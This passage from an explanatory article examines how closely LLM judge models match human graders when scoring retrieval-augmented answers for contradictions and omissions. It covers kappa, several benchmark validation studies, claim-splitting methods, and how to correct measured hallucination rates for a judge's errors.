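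### How often judge models agree with people

Manes and colleagues checked K-QA's judge model, GPT-4, on 50 answers and their 402 physician-written statements. Three physicians labelled each statement as entailed, contradicted or neutral. On average, two physicians chose the same label 83.2% of the time, and GPT-4 matched the majority 83.0% of the time. Manes and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can do this task about as well as a person.

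Some of that agreement is luck. Two people who choose "entailed" for most statements will often agree even if neither reads the answers. Kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The physicians agreed 83.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 44% agreement, since (0.832 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.70. Manes and colleagues give no kappa for GPT-4.

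Zhu and colleagues checked RAGEval's judge on Baichuan-2-7B's answers to 210 questions. Three annotators labelled every key point (kappa 0.77) and settled disagreements by vote. The judge's scores differed from the human ones by 1.67% overall. For hallucination, the gap was 1.42 points in English and 2.97 points in Chinese, with the judge scoring higher than the humans in one language and lower in the other. The six gaps, for three scores in two languages, average about 2.3 points, so the 1.67% must have been calculated another way.

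These gaps are small, but so are many of the differences between models. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama3-8B were only 0.6 points apart on hallucination in English, less than half the judge's gap. The comparison would still be sound if the judge made the same errors for both models, but Zhu and colleagues checked the judge on only one of them.

LiveRAG's organisers compared human and judge scores by team instead of by individual label. More than a dozen annotators graded the 13 leading teams' answers to 105 shared questions, giving up to two points each for coverage, relatedness and general quality. Carmel and colleagues report that the judge's correctness scores correlated at 0.88 with the combined human ranking, 0.82 with coverage, 0.85 with quality and 0.60 with relatedness. The same four teams came top in both rankings, but in a different order.

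With only 13 teams, a correlation of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.96. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers validate automatic scores, also found wide intervals and inconsistent correlations with human judgement, including for judge models.

### Rare contradictions and errors that cancel

The K-QA check gives little evidence about contradictions because it had so few. Across the 13 systems, the judge found contradictions in about 2% to 7% of the statements, averaging 3.4%. At that rate, the 402 statements in the check would include about 14 contradictions. GPT-4 disagreed with the majority on about 68 statements, which could include all 14 or none of them.

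An invented example shows how little kappa helps here. A judge labels 400 statements perfectly, except that it mistakes every contradiction for an omission:

| Correct label | Statements | Judge chooses "entailed" | Judge chooses "neutral" | Judge chooses "contradicted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 240 | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral | 146 | 0 | 146 | 0 |
| Contradicted | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

The judge's labels match the correct ones 96.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.93, but it has not detected any contradictions, so any system it graded would get a hallucination score of zero.

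False alarms can make contradictions look more common than they are. Suppose 30 of 1,000 statements are contradictions, and a judge finds 24 of them but also wrongly flags 3% of the other 970, or about 29. The judge then reports a contradiction rate of 5.3% instead of the true 3%, and more than half of the contradictions it reports are false.

Rarity was less of a problem in the RAGEval check. Baichuan-2-7B contradicted about a fifth of the key points in English and nearly a quarter in Chinese, so the sample probably contained well over 100 contradictions. But Zhu and colleagues compared average scores, in which errors can cancel. If answers contradict 20 of 100 key points, and a judge misses eight of them but wrongly flags eight omissions as contradictions, its hallucination score is correct even though it missed 40% of the contradictions.

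LiveRAG's human review also cannot show whether graders can tell a contradiction from an omission, because the annotators had no separate label for contradictions. An answer that gave the wrong deadline could receive the same coverage grade as one that left the deadline out.

### Testing errors and omissions separately

The most direct recent test is *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which studied notes that AI systems write from recordings of medical consultations. The researchers paired faultless notes with copies that each had one fault. They removed a fact from 293 copies and added or altered something in 202. They then tested eight ways of asking a GPT model to judge a note against the transcript. Fox works for Composo, which evaluates AI systems.

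The judges gave the faulty copy the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered content, counting ties as half. For omissions the range was only 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. In half of the designs, the judges checked only whether the transcript supported the note, which gave them no reason to look for omissions. In the other half, they also checked whether anything important was missing, but the range was still only 54% to 63%. Two of the designs showed the same pattern when run with a Gemini model.

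In practice, a judge sees one note without a faultless copy beside it. The table shows how two of the original designs did on single notes, followed by two methods that first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appears in the note:

| Method | Notes with omissions flagged (%) | Faultless notes flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no verdict on support and completeness | 40.3 | 31.8 |
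| Average of eight scores for support and completeness | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| Separate check of each listed fact | 24.6 | 2.7 |
| One prompt that lists and checks the facts | 36.9 | 6.2 |

The yes/no verdict seems to catch the most omissions, but only because it flags so many answers. Rewording the prompt or taking more votes mainly changed how often the judge reported an omission. Listing the facts first improved detection, probably because it gave the judge something specific to look for. Unlike the first two methods, this one also let the judge reason before answering, but it still missed most of the omissions.

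This supports the use of key points in K-QA and RAGEval, where the judge has a list and doesn't have to work out what might be missing. It is weaker evidence about whether judges confuse the two labels, because Fox and colleagues measured whether judges noticed a fault, and most of the designs did not require them to name its type.

People may not share this weakness. In a study cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

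### Vague and partly correct answers

Some labels are hard to assign even when the grader notices everything. If the shop's chatbot says customers have "about a month" to return goods, one grader could accept this as covering the 30-day rule, and another could call it an omission. A third could call it a contradiction, because a customer who relies on it in a 31-day month may post the parcel a day late.

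Judge models sometimes treat vagueness as an error. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, researchers compared a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with their own. The figures are percentages of all answers:

| Judge's verdict | People considered it correct | People considered it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.2 | 0.9 |
| Incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, with a kappa of about 0.74. Almost all of its errors were rejections of answers that people considered correct. It rejected 15% of those answers, including some that were consistent with the reference answer but not specific enough. The error rate based on its verdicts would be 37.9%, compared with 28.0% based on human judgments.

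People also disagree about how much an omission matters. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar-exam answer that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive provision. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8 points. The examiner who gave 1 did so because the provision was missing, while the one who gave 7 considered it implicit in the reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The models agreed with each other much more closely than the examiners did, but their grades are not necessarily more accurate. One example cannot show how often such disagreements occur.

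### Numbers and negation

Changing a single word can turn a correct answer into a contradiction. In *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, Mehta, Ojo and Curry tested whether automatic scores detect such changes. They used a small language model to rewrite correct answers in eight ways, including changing numbers, adding negations and switching between active and passive voice. They then selected 500 rewritten answers and checked by hand how well each matched the original.

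Each scoring method's result is the chance that it rates an answer with the same meaning above one with a changed meaning. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. On answers with changed numbers, word overlap scored 0.11, so it usually rated the wrong answer higher. A faithfulness check against the source text scored 0.85.

Negation was harder for the faithfulness check, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words using a language model's internal representations, was among the best methods overall but scored only 0.30 to 0.38 on negation. A judge model that compared the meaning of the whole answer scored highest, at 0.70. The shop's evaluator might therefore catch a wrong deadline but miss an answer that wrongly says the shop accepts opened software.

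The results for numbers may be unstable because changing a number nearly always changes the meaning, so the test probably included few number changes that left it intact. Mehta and colleagues recommend combining methods so that one can make up for another's weakness.

### Checking each claim or grading the whole answer

Splitting an answer into claims seems to help an evaluator measure how much of it is wrong. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, took 100 reference answers and made five versions of each, from a faithful paraphrase to one with most of its facts changed. In a passage about American independence, the mildest change moved the date from July 4 to August 5, 1776. The most corrupted version also replaced British rule with Spanish rule.

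A good score should fall steadily as errors increase, giving a correlation close to −1. Judge models that graded the whole answer had correlations of −0.62 to −0.74. A version of Ragas that compares claims with the reference answer had a correlation of −0.87 (95% interval −0.90 to −0.85).

Ragas used a different language model from the direct graders, which may explain part of its lead. The fairest comparison used Llama 3.3 70B for both methods. When Llama graded the answers directly, the correlation was −0.74 (−0.78 to −0.70). When it only split the answers into claims, and a small inference model compared those claims with the reference, the correlation was −0.83 (−0.86 to −0.80). Gharsallah and colleagues changed facts but did not delete any, so their test provides no evidence about omissions. They also ran it in 2025 on models that are now old.

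Splitting an answer into claims can make a judge less accurate when the only question is whether the answer contains any hallucination. On four sets of summaries, Tamber and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a judge catches and the share of sound ones it accepts. GPT-4o scored 73.0% when it checked individual claims and up to 77.4% when it judged whole summaries. The prompts also differed, so splitting may not explain the whole gap.

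One likely cause is that a judge's false alarms accumulate with the number of claims, as real errors do in longer answers. A judge that wrongly rejects 3% of sound claims will flag 26% of faultless answers with ten claims, and 46% if the splitter divides the same answers into 20 claims. Splitting answers too finely can therefore raise the measured hallucination rate even when the answers haven't changed.

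*CCRS* (Muhamed, 2025) proposes grading answers without splitting them into claims, to save time. Llama 3 70B reads the answer and gives it five grades from 0 to 100, including one for correctness and one for recall of the reference answer. Muhamed compared this with RAGChecker's claim-by-claim method on six systems' answers to 4,719 biomedical questions. Direct grading was about five times faster. Its recall grade differed significantly between 13 of the 15 pairs of systems, compared with 12 for RAGChecker's recall and 3 for its precision.

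That is useful for a developer who needs quick comparisons, but finding more differences does not make a score more accurate. A grade that favoured longer answers would also find differences between many systems. Muhamed did not compare either method with human grades. The correctness and recall grades had a correlation of 0.756. The more accurate answers may have been more complete, but the judge may also have based both grades on one general impression.

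Another problem is that 70% of the correctness score depends on an exact match with the reference answer, so an entirely correct answer in different words can get at most 0.3. The average was about 0.2, which is weak evidence of how many answers contained false statements.

### Learning from human-labelled examples

Tamber and colleagues tested FaithJudge, the judge behind one of Vectara's leaderboards, on 75 news articles with ten summaries each. For each summary the judge assessed, its prompt included the other nine summaries of the same article, with the hallucinations people had marked in them.

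The examples raised the balanced accuracy of o3-mini, the best judge without them, from 68.8% to 84.0%, and that of GPT-4o from 65.9% to 79.5%. The articles were unusually difficult because the people who assembled them had chosen ones on which automatic detectors often disagreed.

The counts show where FaithJudge still went wrong:

| Human label | Judge finds no hallucination | Judge finds a hallucination |
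|---|---|---|
| Unwanted hallucination | 74 | 322 |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 |
| Benign: true but not in the article | 50 | 34 |
| No hallucination | 176 | 27 |

The judge missed 19% of the summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 13% of the sound ones. The 84.0% figure excludes the two middle rows, which account for a fifth of the summaries. The judge flagged 40% of the benign cases, which resemble the free shipping in answers A and C.

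FaithJudge suits a benchmark that reuses the same articles for every model. Before using it, a shop would need people to label several answers to each question, which is impractical for a live chatbot. It also checks only for hallucinations, so it does not help a judge find omissions.

### Reference answers that are wrong, dated or incomplete

Even a perfect judge will give wrong labels if the reference answer is wrong. Suppose the shop extends its return window to 60 days but nobody updates the reference. The judge will mark answer A's correct deadline as a contradiction and give full credit to answers that still say 30 days. If the reference leaves out free shipping, the judge won't penalize an answer that also leaves it out.

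Even references written by experts can be incomplete. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average per note was 10.7 in the first collection and 7.1 in the second. In the first collection, 56% of all discrepancies were missing facts. Their standard was strict, since a concise note can reasonably leave out some details. Still, a grader who treats such notes as complete will overlook many omissions.

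Experts also have to decide which omissions matter. K-QA's doctors divided the statements into Must Have and Nice to Have by discussing them until they agreed, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed independently. Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of the same details and got a kappa of 0.18. Kappa rose to 0.66 with a written rubric, but they had also changed one of the models and the set of details.

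Checking for outdated information seems difficult even when the judge has the evidence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested seven models on answers that relied on clauses which newer versions had replaced. Even with a record of each clause's status, the judges flagged between 2 and 37 of 42 correct answers, often for reasons unrelated to whether the clause was still valid. A simple lookup in the same record, without a language model, flags exactly the clauses marked as replaced. The shop could do the same by storing an expiry date with each version of its policy.

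### What a sound validation would report

A sound validation would include a table comparing human labels with judge labels, with separate rows for covered, contradicted and omitted key points. Readers could then see how many contradictions the judge labeled correctly and how many it labeled as omissions. FaithJudge's table comes close to this for hallucinations but has no row for omissions.

Each error rate also needs a confidence interval. FaithJudge caught 81% of the unwanted hallucinations, with a 95% interval of about 77% to 85%. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater because the ten summaries of an article are not independent. If a judge found 11 of 14 contradictions, about the number in K-QA's check, its detection rate would be 79%, with a 95% interval of 52% to 92%.

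Narrowing that interval to about five points either way would take roughly 250 contradictions. At K-QA's average rate, physicians would have to label about 7,200 statements to find that many. It would take less work to plant known errors and omissions in correct answers, as Fox and colleagues did, and then label a smaller sample of real answers to check whether the planted faults were unusually easy to spot.

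The validation should also require the judge to identify the right fault, because a judge that rejects answer A for its tone has not detected the wrong deadline. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, counting any complaint about a faulty answer as a success raised the judges' detection rates by 19 to 74 points.

Once the error rates are known, an evaluator can use them to correct a published hallucination rate:

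Corrected rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the earlier example, the judge found 80% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged 3% of everything else, which gave a measured rate of 5.3%. The correction gives (0.053 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 3%, which is the true rate.

Correcting a hallucination rate for the judge's errors works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers. A judge's agreement with people can vary widely between document collections. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Oro, Granata and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic scores with human grades. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, a Ragas correctness score correlated with human grades at 0.67 on questions about books, 0.78 on questions about films, and 0.53 on 50 questions about Italian asset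 management. A shop correcting its chatbot's hallucination rate would therefore have to measure the judge's errors on questions about its own policies.
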